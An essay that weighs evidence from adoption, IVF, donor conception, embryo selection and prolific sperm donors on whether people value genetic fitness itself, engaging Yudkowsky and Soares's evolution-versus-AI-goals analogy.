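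Germany recorded 3,517 adoptions in 2025, according to the federal statistics office's release *Zahl der Adoptionen sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf niedrigsten Stand* (2026). In three-quarters of them, a step-parent adopted a partner's child, as Ellerton (2026) reports from the same figures in *Adoption Statistics Reveal Discrimination Against LGBTQ+ Families*. Couples adopted only 819 children unrelated to them. Mothers' female partners adopted another 1,586 children, who were on average not yet two years old. Most of these women had probably planned the child with the mother, and they took on the full work of raising a child who carried none of their genes. But no existing method allows two women to both be a child's genetic parents, so their choice doesn't show what they would have preferred.

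### Preference or shortage?

The rarity of adoption in the United States is weak evidence that people prefer genetic children, because those who want to adopt often can't. Few pregnant women place a baby for adoption, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Why Most Americans Admire Adoption But Don't Choose It* concludes that most never consider it. Couples who want a newborn therefore compete for a small number of infants, and private adoption is expensive.

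England provides better evidence, because more children than approved families are waiting for a match there. From April to December 2025, 3,010 children were waiting, compared with 1,350 families, according to V2 Radio's *'Worrying decline' in families approved to adopt a child, charity warns* (2026). The children's charity Coram (2026) counted 3,180 new registrations by would-be adopters in the year to March 2026, after declines in each of the last five years. Yet 23% of people in Coram's research were prepared to consider adopting. A lack of children waiting for adoption can't explain why so few of these people register.

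They may have reasons other than wanting a child with their own genes. Half of the waiting children had entered care at least 18 months earlier, so they were no longer newborns, and many had presumably had a bad start in life. A couple who turn down a four-year-old with a painful history may be put off by the history, or may want a baby. Over a thousand approved families were waiting at the same time as the children, which suggests that even committed adopters often don't feel able to take the children who need a home. Adopters must also get through months of assessment that couples who conceive don't face.

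Fertility clinics may add to the preference. In Christian Today's *Number of children waiting for adoption surges*, Carol Homden, Coram's chief executive, says that couples now go through more rounds of IVF before they consider adoption. In the same article, Alastair Sutcliffe, a professor of paediatrics, argues that clinics have a financial reason not to promote adoption. Kirkman-Brown and Martins (2020) make a related criticism from inside the field in *'Genes versus children'*. They describe couples with poor chances who repeatedly undergo invasive treatment in the hope of a genetic child, without considering whether donation or adoption would be more likely to make them parents.

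Couples don't get the preference only from clinics, though. Most of them already have it when they arrive.

### Why infertile couples want a genetic child

The most detailed evidence comes from two fertility clinics in Belgium. In *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017) sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples within a month of their first consultation. About half replied, 104 women and 91 men. When asked how important it was that a child be genetically their own, 35% said they wanted only a genetic child, 31% did not think they would want any other, 31% preferred a genetic child but would consider one who was not, and 2% did not care.

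Two-thirds of these people doubted that they would want a child without the genetic tie, or were sure that they wouldn't. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want a child to raise. However, the sample was biased towards this result. People who don't mind about genes have less reason to go to a fertility clinic, and about 95% of the respondents saw no reason why they couldn't have a genetic child, so they could rule out the alternatives without expecting to end up childless. The few women who did see a reason attached less importance to the tie. They may have cared less from the start, or they may have been adjusting their wishes to what was possible.

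The preference also varies widely between groups. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys in which 78% of the public in Canada but 35% in Sweden considered a genetic tie important. *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults* reports that 34% of the 244 people who answered the question thought a genetic tie important. The surveys differ in wording, but a gap this large suggests that culture and circumstances strongly influence the preference.

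Hendriks and colleagues also collected 30 reasons for wanting a genetic child from earlier research, sorted them into 11 groups and had the respondents rate each one. On their scale, 0 is "not important", 3.3 is "somewhat important", 6.7 is "important" and 10 is "of the utmost importance". Seven of the groups show the range.

| Group of reasons | Average score | An example from the group |
|---|---|---|
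| To experience a natural process | 6.1 | The child should represent the union of both partners |
| To ensure sovereignty | 4.4 | No genetic parent outside the family can interfere |
| To protect the relationship | 4.3 | Having only one genetic parent in the couple might cause friction |
| To procreate my genes | 3.5 | The respondent wants to carry on "my genes and bloodline" |
| To bond with the child | 3.5 | The respondent expects a better bond with a genetic child |
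| To ensure the child's well-being | 3.3 | Unknown genetic parents might pass on a disease |
| To prevent social stigma | 1.0 | Others might look down on the family |

Passing on one's genes comes out as a minor reason, and even the score of 3.5 probably overstates people's interest in genes, because it covers a group of reasons that also includes wanting to recognize oneself in the child, to maintain one's ethnic group and to know that one is fertile. A man who wants to see his own father's chin on his son would score highly without thinking about genetics.

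People in interviews mostly talk about likeness and lineage too. In *Views of male childhood cancer survivors on fertility preservation and restoration*, four of five men hoped for biological children, and their reasons included recognizing themselves and their families in the child and continuing the family name. Some of the men in *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* simply wanted the baby to be theirs. Like the desire for sex, these wishes are proxies for fitness, but they are much closer proxies, because for nearly all of human history the only reliable way to get a child who looked like you was to reproduce.

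Both the men and the women thought it more important that the child be genetically their partner's than that it be their own: 43% wanted only a child who was genetically their partner's, while 35% wanted only a child who was genetically their own. Someone who wanted to spread their own genes would have the opposite priorities. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how much their partner cares, or may want to make sure that their partner stays committed to the family. Wanting a committed partner could well have served fitness in the past, but it is still a wish about the partner rather than about spreading one's genes.

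The respondents also rated 51 reasons for wanting a child of any kind, and said whether a child who was not genetically theirs could satisfy each. Of those who answered, 49% said that at least one of the reasons to do with a child's love required a genetic child. The share was 77% for leaving a legacy. People who want a genetic child because they expect to love it more, or to be loved more by it, value the genetic tie as a means to something else. They might give up that preference if they learned that adoptive parents love their children just as much. Hendriks and colleagues caution that people tend to overestimate how badly an unwanted outcome will make them feel.

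Philosophers who criticize the preference rely on the same point. *Postmenopausal Motherhood Reloaded* summarizes an argument by Neil Levy and Mianna Lotz that couples who want a genetic child as an expression of their love are mistaken, because it is the decision to raise a child together that expresses it. Heidi Mertes, quoted in *Biogenetic ties and parent‐child relationships*, grants that likeness creates a bond and that mixing two genomes is "a romantic thought", but she denies that a good relationship needs a genetic link. These arguments can only persuade people who want the genetic tie for the sake of love or closeness, not people who want their genes copied as an end in itself.

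The questionnaire can't show how many people are of each kind, because people often don't know why they want something, and an evolved preference for their own offspring could influence them without appearing among the reasons they give. Some parents feel the lack of a genetic tie as a loss even when they have a child to raise. *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood* describes how Singapore's Court of Appeal allowed parents to sue for "loss of genetic affinity" after a clinic's mix-up.

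### How parents treat children who don't share their genes

How parents treat a child is better evidence than how they expect to feel. If parents responded to genetic relatedness itself, they should give less to both adopted children and stepchildren than to children who carry their genes.

Stepchildren do fare worse. Segal and colleagues cite the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who found that stepchildren were 40 times as likely to suffer physical abuse as children who lived with their biological parents, and up to 100 times as likely to be killed by a step-parent. Such killings are very rare, so even the larger ratio is compatible with nearly all step-parents being harmless. Stepfamilies also differ from other families in more than genetics, since step-parents usually join the family because they want the partner rather than the child.

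Adoptive parents, by contrast, deliberately sought a child. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared family types in a large American study of young children. According to Segal and colleagues, the sociologists found that adoptive parents gave their children more resources and were more involved with their children's schools than other parents. Adoptive parents were also richer and better educated. After adjusting for these differences, the sociologists found that adoptive and biological parents invested about equally overall, though adoptive parents still did more of some things, such as playing games and building things with their children.

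The remaining problem is that adopters are a selected group. Agencies screen them, and people who put up with the screening want a child very much. Comparing average biological parents with unusually keen adoptive ones could therefore show equal care even if both would favour a genetic child. Some comparisons do find a difference between families. Segal and colleagues cite a study by Anne Case and colleagues in which American families with biological children spent 5% more on food than families with adopted, step- or foster children, and the adopted children were as badly off as the step- and foster children.

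Comparing siblings avoids much of this difficulty because the parents are the same. *Adoption Status and Parental Investments* (Gibby, Wikle and Thomas, 2021) used American surveys of families with both adopted and biological children. In time diaries covering 1,152 children, parents spent less time each day with the adopted ones, including less time one-on-one. Among 34,673 children in another survey, 90% were in families that sent all or none of the siblings to private school. Where siblings differed, the adopted child was less likely to be the one at private school. Gibby and colleagues suspect that selection effects explain why adopted children appeared to have an advantage in earlier research.

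Kyle Gibson had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Differential parental investment in families with both adopted and genetic children* (2009). In the American families he studied, parents invested more in the adopted children. Those children had also completed less schooling and were more likely to have been arrested, to have divorced, or to have needed treatment for addiction or mental illness. Gibson concluded that parents gave them more because they needed more, not because they were the favourites. The two studies needn't contradict each other, since a parent can spend less time with a child at the age of eight and more money on the same child at twenty-five. But greater need makes it hard to infer favouritism from how much a child receives. Dienekes's blog post on the study, *Parental investment on adopted children* (2009), lists three possible causes of the adopted children's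 problems: bad experiences before adoption, inherited risks, and a strained relationship because parent and child are genetically unlike. Only the third would mean that the lack of a genetic tie itself did harm.

Segal and colleagues tried to match the children more closely by studying "virtual twins", unrelated siblings of nearly the same age who grow up together. The children were six years old on average. In 41 of the 135 pairs, one child was adopted and the other was the parents' biological child. Parents rated the two equally on favourable traits, but gave the adopted child higher scores on unfavourable ones. The higher scores could reflect a slight bias against the adopted child or a real difference in behaviour. With only 41 pairs, a modest difference on favourable traits could also have gone undetected.

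Evidence from grandparents comes from much larger samples. *Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring* (Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch, 2020) analysed two European surveys, each with more than 27,000 pairs of a grandparent and an adult child. In both surveys, grandparents were as likely to look after children in adoptive families as in biological ones, but less likely to look after children in step-families. Adoptive families are rare, so the surveys probably contained few of them and could have missed a small difference. Still, grandparents are less likely than adoptive parents to have been selected for their eagerness, because they did not apply to adopt and no agency chose them, although agencies do sometimes ask whether the wider family will accept the child.

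Adopted children on the whole do much better than stepchildren. If relatedness alone governed care, the two groups would do about equally badly. Any bias against adopted children seems small compared with the effect of whether the adult wanted a child in the first place.

Tanskanen and colleagues explain this by attachment. Adults become attached to children they look after from an early age, and in the small communities of the past these children were usually their own or relatives. Selection could therefore give parents feelings that depended on cues of relatedness, such as closeness and likeness, without giving them any way to detect genes. These cues are unreliable. Bressan and Kramer (2015), in *Human Kin Detection*, note that people across cultures insist that a baby looks like its mother's husband, and that observers see more resemblance between strangers once they believe them to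 be related. A father who wrongly believes that a child is his can love it as much as any other father. His feelings depend on his belief and on the years he has spent with the child, and a later DNA test may or may not change them.

Some women have given birth to children who carry no genes from them or their partners. In a study of 21 families who had used a donated embryo, cited by Segal and colleagues, parenting quality was no different from that in families who had used IVF with their own eggs and sperm. The sample is tiny and consists of people who had already accepted the idea of having a child who wasn't genetically theirs, but it shows that parents can go through pregnancy and parenthood without the genetic tie.

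### Replacing a child's DNA

In all of these cases, parents who give up the genetic tie also give up the likeness, the family line and the mixture of both partners. A parent who refuses to adopt might be refusing because of any of these. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a DNA replacement that removes the genes and leaves as much of the rest as possible. The treated person becomes immune to every illness and lives longer in good health, with no change of personality and no harmful side effects.

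Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly all parents to accept the treatment in the end. They conclude from this that people like having children and families, and may want to pass on some of their traits, but that most people don't care about genetic fitness itself. A parent who truly wanted to propagate their DNA would have to see the treatment as a disaster, however healthy it made the child.

This is a prediction about a technology that doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares base it on how people have adopted earlier ones. Research on fertility patients supports a weaker version of it. *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility* reviews experiments in which patients chose between hypothetical treatments, and reports that they never gave the chance of pregnancy more weight than risks to the child's health. People who badly want a baby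 still put its health first, so it is easy to believe that they would also put its health ahead of its DNA.

Someone who thinks that people partly pursue fitness could reply in several ways. One reply is that the treatment's health benefits are too large to reveal whether parents also value their genes. Suppose one parent would accept the replacement for no benefit, while another would accept it only if it cut the child's risk of serious illness by at least ten percentage points. Both would accept a treatment that cured every disease, although the second cares a good deal about genes. Parents' acceptance can show that they value their children's health more than their DNA, but showing that they place no value on the DNA would require a treatment that did almost nothing except replace it.

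The timing of the parents' choice also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the treatment of a person who already exists and whom the parents already love. By then, any wish for a genetic child has already had its effect. Many of the same parents might object if a clinic offered them, before conception, a healthier embryo with none of their genes. A third of the Belgian respondents wanted only a child who was genetically theirs, and they would probably refuse. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease already face a similar choice. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* points out that they could have a healthy child through donated eggs or sperm, or by adopting, and that demand for editing an embryo's genes depends on their also wanting the child to be genetically theirs.

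A further difficulty is what counts as a copy of a gene. If the new machinery stored the same hereditary information as the old DNA and passed it on to grandchildren, the parents' genes would arguably have survived in a new material, and the parents would have lost no fitness by agreeing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the bargain as trading away genomes, so they evidently mean a real loss. The test would be cleaner if the machinery left the child unchanged but passed none of the parents' genetic sequences to later generations. More parents might hesitate over that version, especially those who hope for grandchildren who take after them.

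Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may really care about propagating their genes, but they are sceptical even of these. They suggest that a man who tries to have as many genetic children as possible may want to beat the competition, and would compete over DNA-free children if everybody else had them. That may be true of some of these men. But if any apparent concern for genes can be explained by another motive, no behaviour we can observe today would count against their view, and the case for it would rest entirely on what people would do with a treatment that nobody can offer them.

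The best argument that people partly pursue genetic fitness is that wanting children of one's own flesh and blood is about as close to wanting genetic fitness as a mind with no concept of genes could have come. It makes people prefer their own children to other people's when they can have either, which the simple desire for sex does not. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this desire was close enough only while nobody could have a child of their own flesh and blood without passing on their genes. If parents rank the child's health, or its likeness to them, even slightly above its DNA, a cheap enough technology will lead them to give up the DNA completely, even if they mildly prefer to keep it. For now, people who want a child of their own can seldom have one without passing on their genes, and some pay a great deal to do so.

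## What does the demand for fertility treatment show?

IVF is an expensive and unpleasant way to have a child. A woman injects hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, a doctor draws them out with a needle, and a laboratory fertilizes them. A few days later the clinic places an embryo in her womb and can freeze any others for later attempts. People who go through this want a child. We can better tell whether they also care about its genes when they can choose between a child who carries their genes and an easier or more promising way to have one who doesn't.

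### How many people use IVF, and what it costs them

Researchers have made the first worldwide count of IVF births, using the records of an international monitoring committee. They estimate that 10 to 13 million babies had been born by 2018, and 13 to 17 million by 2024 (Lyne, 2025, *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*). ESHRE, the European society of fertility specialists, estimates in its *ART Fact Sheet* (2025) that clinics now carry out about four million treatment cycles a year, leading to about a million births. That is less than 1% of births worldwide.

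The newest regional and national counts come from ESHRE's *More than 1.15 million fertility treatment cycles reported across Europe*, *Assisted Reproductive Technology in Japan*, ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) and HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026). (ASRM is the American society for reproductive medicine, and the HFEA regulates fertility clinics in the UK.)

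| Place and year | Treatment cycles | Babies |
|---|---|---|
| Europe (36 countries), 2023 | 1,156,316 | 247,021 |
| Japan, 2023 | 561,664 | 85,048 |
| United States, 2024 | 449,772 | 100,158 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | over 76,000 | about 21,400 |

Countries count cycles differently, so dividing one column by the other gives only a rough idea of how often treatment fails. In CDC's figures for 2022, 42% of American cycles were only for freezing eggs or embryos, while the British figure excludes such cycles. IVF babies made up 2.6% of American births in 2022 and 3.2% of British births in 2024.

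Most cycles don't produce a baby, and the success rate falls quickly with age. Georgina Chambers, who helped lead the worldwide count, told Lyne that about 30% of cycles succeed for women aged 35, 15% at 40 and 10% at 42. If every cycle had the same independent chance, a woman would need two cycles at 35, five at 40 and seven at 42 for a better-than-even chance of having a baby. Many patients give up before then. Kirkman-Brown and Martins cite research in which about one in four stopped treatment, and note that many do so because of the strain and lost hope, even when money isn't the obstacle.

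Money is often the obstacle, though. PR Newswire's *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* (2026) describes a study of 22 countries and regions that calculated what patients pay, on average, for one IVF baby. After subsidies, the cost ranged from 13% of a typical household's yearly income in Israel to 825% in most of Africa. A cost half as high was associated with 2.67 times as many births from treatment. A price cut might have a smaller effect than this comparison between countries suggests, because countries that subsidize treatment may also have more people who need it. The lead researcher also works for a company, Conceivable Life Sciences. But the differences are so large that the low worldwide use of IVF can't mean that few infertile people want it.

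In the same study, South Korea's share of births from fertility treatment was 11.8%, slightly above Spain's. So even in a country with a very low birth rate, many people want a child enough to go through IVF.

### When infertile men could father their own children

Before the 1990s, a man with very few or very weak sperm had little chance of fathering a child, even with IVF. His partner could still have a baby through donor insemination, in which a clinic places a donor's sperm in her womb. Then clinics introduced intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), in which an embryologist injects a single sperm into an egg. This allows many of these men to become genetic fathers. ICSI is much harder on the woman than donor insemination, because she has to go through IVF even if she is fertile.

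British couples took up ICSI quickly. The charity Progress Educational Trust reported that clinics carried out 80 ICSI cycles in 1991 and 9,295 in 1997–98. In 1997–98, ICSI grew by 40% and donor insemination fell by 11%. Donor insemination cycles fell by 57% from 1992/93 to 1998/99, from 25,623 to 11,035, according to *Donor insemination* (2009), a chapter in a clinical handbook. Part of that fall may have come from patients needing fewer attempts, since the typical clinic's birth rate per cycle roughly doubled, so births are the better measure. HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) reports that almost 2,400 children were conceived with donor sperm in 1994 and about 900 in 2006, a drop of more than 60%, and attributes the drop to ICSI.

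Many couples seem to have chosen a more invasive treatment than donor insemination mainly so that the man could be the genetic father. Donor insemination would also have given them a pregnancy, a newborn and a child with the mother's genes. IVF's effectiveness probably doesn't explain the change, because couples could have had IVF with a donor's sperm, and the count of births includes those children. A 2005 change in the law ended donors' anonymity and may have put some couples off, but the number of insemination cycles had already been far below its old level for years.

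Something similar may have happened in China. *Comparison of Clinical Outcomes, Risks, and Costs* describes a large hospital where treatments with donor sperm declined while fertility treatment as a whole grew. The hospital's doctors think this happened partly because of a technique for taking sperm directly from the testicles of men who have none in their semen, and partly because new sperm banks had opened elsewhere. The new banks would have drawn patients away regardless of how much they wanted a genetically related child.

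The fall in donor births is good evidence that people want more than any baby. But it doesn't fit well with the idea that each person wants to spread their own genes, because the woman goes through the treatment and her genetic contribution is the same whether the sperm is her partner's or a donor's. If anything, she might have more grandchildren with a donor. Kirkman-Brown and Martins cite evidence that boys conceived through ICSI seem to inherit their fathers' poor sperm production, and that birth defects are more common with ICSI than with donor sperm. Couples in the 1990s can't have known much of this, but a woman who chose ICSI was still probably thinking of her partner, or of the family they would be together. That agrees with the Belgian survey, in which people cared more about having their partner's genetic child than about having their own.

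Births from donor sperm in the UK later rose again, to more than 2,800 in 2019. HFEA attributes the rise mainly to single women and female couples, who gained better access to treatment and have no male partner to provide sperm, so it doesn't suggest that infertile men had stopped caring about having genetic children.

We also can't measure how much men care today by counting ICSI cycles, because clinics often use ICSI when there is nothing wrong with the man's sperm. *Does intracytoplasmic sperm injection outperform conventional in vitro fertilization* reports that nearly 60% of IVF cycles worldwide now use it.

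### Donor eggs, usually after failure

Egg donation is IVF with another woman's eggs. The patient gives birth to the child, who usually has her partner's genes but none of hers. Egg donation works well for older women because success depends mostly on the donor's age. In HFEA's figures for 2018 and 2019, embryos from patients' own eggs led to a birth 5% of the time for women aged 43 to 50, compared with over 30% for embryos from donor eggs.

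Even so, most women seem reluctant to give up on their own eggs. In 2020, nearly half of IVF treatments for British women aged 45 to 50 used donor eggs. Women aged 43 and 44 had almost as little chance of success with their own eggs, but their treatments were only about a third as likely to use a donor's. These shares exaggerate the reluctance somewhat because they count treatments, so a woman who fails four times with her own eggs counts four times, while one who succeeds on her first try with a donor's counts once. Donor eggs can also be hard to find, and from 2016 to 2020 the health service paid for only 11% of the IVF cycles that used them, compared with 40% of cycles that used a couple's own eggs and sperm.

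Of British IVF births in 2024, 81% came from the patient's egg and her partner's sperm, the HFEA reports. Another 13% came from the patient's egg and a donor's sperm, and 5% from a donor's egg and the partner's sperm. Only 1% of these babies had neither the patient's genes nor her partner's. US clinics carry out nearly 20,000 transfers a year with donated eggs or embryos, according to ASRM's *Oocyte or embryo donation to women of advanced reproductive age* (2016).

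It is unclear how many failures it takes before patients turn to a donor. Kirkman-Brown and Martins found that most professional bodies recommend donor eggs after IVF has failed, without saying how many failed cycles are reasonable. They write that people usually decide to use a donor after years of trying. Some of the couples interviewed for *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment* ruled out donors from the start, while others wanted to try with their own eggs and sperm first and would consider a donor if that failed.

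We can roughly estimate how strong a preference this implies. Kirkman-Brown and Martins cite estimates that a typical 40-year-old woman has a 23% chance of a baby with her own eggs and a 55% chance with a donor's. Suppose she can afford only one of the two. Let a child from a donor's egg be worth 1 to her, a genetic child *V*, and no child 0. She should use her own eggs only if 0.23 × *V* is greater than 0.55, so a genetic child must be worth at least 2.4 times as much to her as a child from a donor's egg. If she cared only about her own genetic fitness, a child from a donor's egg would be worth nothing to her, and she wouldn't accept one however many times her own eggs failed. Spending the money on her nieces and nephews would do more for her fitness, because they share some of her genes.

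Most women can try their own eggs first and keep donation in reserve, so they might do so even if they valued a genetic child only slightly more. Many patients also overestimate their chances with their own eggs, so some who persist may think they are giving up much less than they are.

An economic experiment suggests that patients' preference for a genetically related child is weaker than their behaviour implies. *The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) reports how 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility chose between hypothetical treatments that differed in cost, safety, pregnancy rate and whether the child would be genetically theirs. The patients would give up the genetic tie to save €3,500, to raise the pregnancy rate by 18%, or to lower the risk to the child's health by 3.6%. Given those trade-offs, a 40-year-old should readily switch to donor eggs.

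This is hard to reconcile with the Belgian survey, in which a third of people wanted only a child who was genetically their own. But those people had only just come to a clinic, and nearly all expected to be able to have a genetic child. Patients with severe infertility may have grown used to the idea of a donor, or those who couldn't accept it may have left treatment. People also spend hypothetical money more easily than real money. And the experiment found no clear effect of genetic parenthood on the patients' choices, so the €3,500 figure is very uncertain. I would not treat it as a price, but it does count against the idea that most infertile people want only a genetic child.

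Couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease are also reluctant to use a donor. Most of those interviewed for *Hereditary diseases and child wish* would consider a donor only if other medical procedures failed, and most disliked the idea that only one partner would be the genetic parent. One man who had come to accept using a donor said that in the end the question was whether you wanted a child.

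Some women in female couples carry a child who isn't genetically theirs when they could have conceived one who was. In reciprocal IVF, doctors fertilize one woman's egg with donor sperm and place the embryo in the other woman's womb. HFEA gives this as one reason why more female couples now use IVF. If the woman who carries the child is fertile, she could have conceived her own genetic child by insemination, which is simpler and cheaper. Some of these women may not be able to use their own eggs, and some couples may take turns providing the egg. But the others go through pregnancy for a child with none of their genes, apparently so that both women have a physical tie to the child.

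### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a few dozen genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors replace the nuclear DNA in a donor's egg with that from the mother's egg, either before or just after fertilization. Nuclear DNA holds all the other genes. The child gets its mitochondria almost entirely from the donor and nearly all its other genes from the two parents. In 2025, a team in Newcastle reported the first eight babies from the British programme.

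Every woman who has this treatment already has a donor's egg available. Doctors could fertilize that egg unmodified with her partner's sperm, and she could carry a child without her faulty mitochondria. The more complicated procedure gives her a child with her own nuclear genes, but she may be accepting a greater risk to the child. Kirkman-Brown and Martins wrote in 2020 that the risks were almost certainly higher than with an ordinary donor egg, and that the demand for genetic children had left those risks "barely discussed".

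The women's choice shows that they wanted a genetic child, but a wish for family likeness would explain this just as well as a wish to spread their genes. The treatment replaces a few faulty genes, so it is a very small version of the DNA replacement that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. It can't test their prediction, though, because a healthy child is also more likely to have children of its own.

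### Late starts and small families

Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would start having children early, when conceiving usually costs nothing. IVF patients tend to start late. In the UK they begin treatment at 34.8 on average, and in Japan the average patient is 37.3. Some had a medical problem that would have made conceiving difficult at any age, and others met a partner late. But many people who pay a lot for one child at 40 could probably have had two or three without treatment if they had started at 25.

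More people are also paying to keep the option of a genetic child open. In the UK, about 700 patients froze their eggs in 2014 and 5,580 in 2024, according to the HFEA. If they only wanted to be pregnant and raise a child, they could wait and use a donor's eggs. Freezing their own therefore suggests that they value the genetic tie, though they also value whatever they are postponing children for.

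Chambers told Lyne that IVF is good at preventing childlessness but not at giving women as many children as they would otherwise have had. She thinks it may even lower birth rates, because some people put off having children in the mistaken belief that IVF will work later. Patients' small families don't show that they want only one child, since age, money and exhaustion stop many of them from having more. Patients are also a selected group. About one person in six experiences infertility at some point, but those who don't want a child very much, or can't afford treatment, seldom reach a clinic.

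### What parents look for in an embryo

IVF often produces several embryos, and parents can have them tested before choosing one. The most common tests check for a single disease gene or for the wrong number of chromosomes, an error that often prevents a successful pregnancy. *Patient Willingness‐To‐Pay and Preferences for Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy*, a Japanese experiment, found that couples were willing to pay about $541 for each additional embryo tested for chromosome errors.

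Some American clinics now also rank embryos by polygenic score, a sum of many small genetic effects that predicts a trait. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) reports that parents use the scores to look for a low risk of conditions such as cancer, schizophrenia and type 2 diabetes, or for traits such as intelligence and physical appearance. In surveys, most Americans approved of selecting against disease, and about half accepted selecting for intelligence. Of the ten countries the paper reviews, only the United States clearly allows the practice. The UK forbids it, and most of the others probably do too.

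Ishii's list of traits does not include how many children an embryo is likely to have one day. A fitness-maximizer would care more about that than about intelligence or looks, except where these led to more descendants. However, parents would gain very little by selecting for it. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ.

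With a realistic number of embryos, the gain would be tiny. Suppose that a score explained 1% of the variation in how many children people have, and that the standard deviation was 1.3 children. The variance in scores among embryos from the same parents is only about half that among unrelated people. The highest-scoring of five embryos would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for that family. Choosing it would raise the number of children that child could be expected to have by 1.16 × √(0.01 ÷ 2) × 1.3, or about 0.1. So even a couple who cared only about fitness might not bother with the test, since they would gain far more by having another baby, and the man could gain more still by donating sperm.

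## Why do a few men father hundreds of children by donation while most men never donate?

For a man who wanted as many descendants as possible, few strategies would work better than donating sperm. Each child would carry as many of his genes as a child he raised himself, but other people would raise it. *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an essay that recommends donating as a form of charity, quotes the director of the Danish sperm bank Cryos as saying that his average donor would have 25 children. If such a donor made a two-hour visit every week for three years, he would spend 312 hours, or about twelve and a half hours per child.

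If men pursued genetic fitness, they would compete to donate sperm, and sperm banks could charge them for it. Instead, the banks pay donors an average of $35 to $50 per specimen in the United States and about £35 in the UK, according to OUPblog. On this argument, most men must not want to spread their genes very much, since they could be paid to do it and don't bother.

### From evolutionary psychology to AI

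The argument goes back to a dispute over whether people behave in ways that maximize their reproductive success. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons denied that the human mind contains any general "reproductive striving". He compared a mind with the single rule of maximizing offspring to a chess program whose only instruction was to win. He also pointed out that people knowingly have fewer children than they could, since everyone has seen ordinary couples with very large families and few choose to copy them. The evolutionary psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson took the same view in 1988, writing that "no one imagines" fitness to be a goal in any direct sense (quoted in *Response to Buller*).

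Steven Pinker's tribute to Symons, *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (Quillette, 2025), applies this to sperm banks. Selection could only give people desires that used to lead to children, so Pinker thinks we should expect that sperm banks "are not plagued by reverse embezzlement", meaning men secretly depositing their own sperm. In *Against Nature*, he wrote that nobody really strives to spread their genes apart from a fertility doctor who had inseminated patients with his own semen, the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners, "and other weirdos".

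Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that people compete for promotions and places at elite universities far more than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. They add that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected to this line of thought in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with the writer TekhneMakre. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and to others who have committed serious crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre agreed that most of these men probably do pursue fitness, but thought there were very few of them. TekhneMakre doesn't count a man as pursuing fitness if he would obviously have had more children by trying to. This excludes Elon Musk despite his large family,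 because he could have had far more children by donating sperm.

### Men who sought many children

The best-known prolific donor is Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who has fathered at least 550 children, according to Donorkind, a Dutch foundation for donor-conceived people. Donorkind and one of the mothers went to court to stop him, as Hart van Nederland's *Massadonor biecht op in brief* (2026) recounts. In April 2023 a court in The Hague banned him from donating to any new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each violation. The court found that he had deliberately misled parents about how many children he already had.

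In August 2026 the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported on another such donor, a 43-year-old man from the Groningen region whom the press calls Simon. *Nieuwsuur* first counted 121 children. Days later it obtained a letter in which he told parents there were at least 199. Of these, 172 were born in the Netherlands, 15 in Germany, 11 in Belgium and one elsewhere in Europe. Another woman was still pregnant.

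Simon reached that number by using several aliases, donating through more than one sperm bank and looking for women online (OOG Groningen's *Aantal kinderen massadonor Simon blijkt hoger*, 2026). The sperm bank of Groningen's university hospital turned him away in 2021, after he had fathered seven children with five women there, but he continued through other banks and in private (GIC's *Massadonor Simon was bekend bij UMCG*). The women he met online said he had lied to them about how many children he had.

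Other private donors have reported similar totals. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* lists Ed Houben, who reported about 136 children in 2015, and an Englishman who claimed 800 by January 2016. These figures come from the men themselves, who have reasons to exaggerate or understate them. Simon had given mothers several different numbers in the months before his letter.

Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, announced in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. By his account, he first donated sperm to help a friend, then gave more because the head of the clinic told him that good donors were scarce. Those donations could have been favours, but a Moscow clinic later advertised free IVF for women who used his sperm, with Durov paying for the treatment. He is therefore a counterexample to the claim, made in the sperm bank argument, that men don't pay for the chance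 to father children they will not raise.

### Donors who never chose the number

Other men father as many children without trying to. At Cryos, some donors have more than 100, because the bank keeps selling a popular donor's samples long after he donated them. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* mentions "donor 7042", a Danish man who had 99 children and a genetic disease that the screening missed. An American donor had 150 children by 2011 and more than 200 two years later.

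These men's fitness is as high as Simon's, but they made much the same decision as any other donor and may not have known how many children they had. When a donor in Texas asked his sperm bank how many children to expect, the bank told him that five was a safe estimate. The founder of the Donor Sibling Registry, an American website that helps half-siblings find each other, has met men who were shocked to learn that they had more than 200 children.

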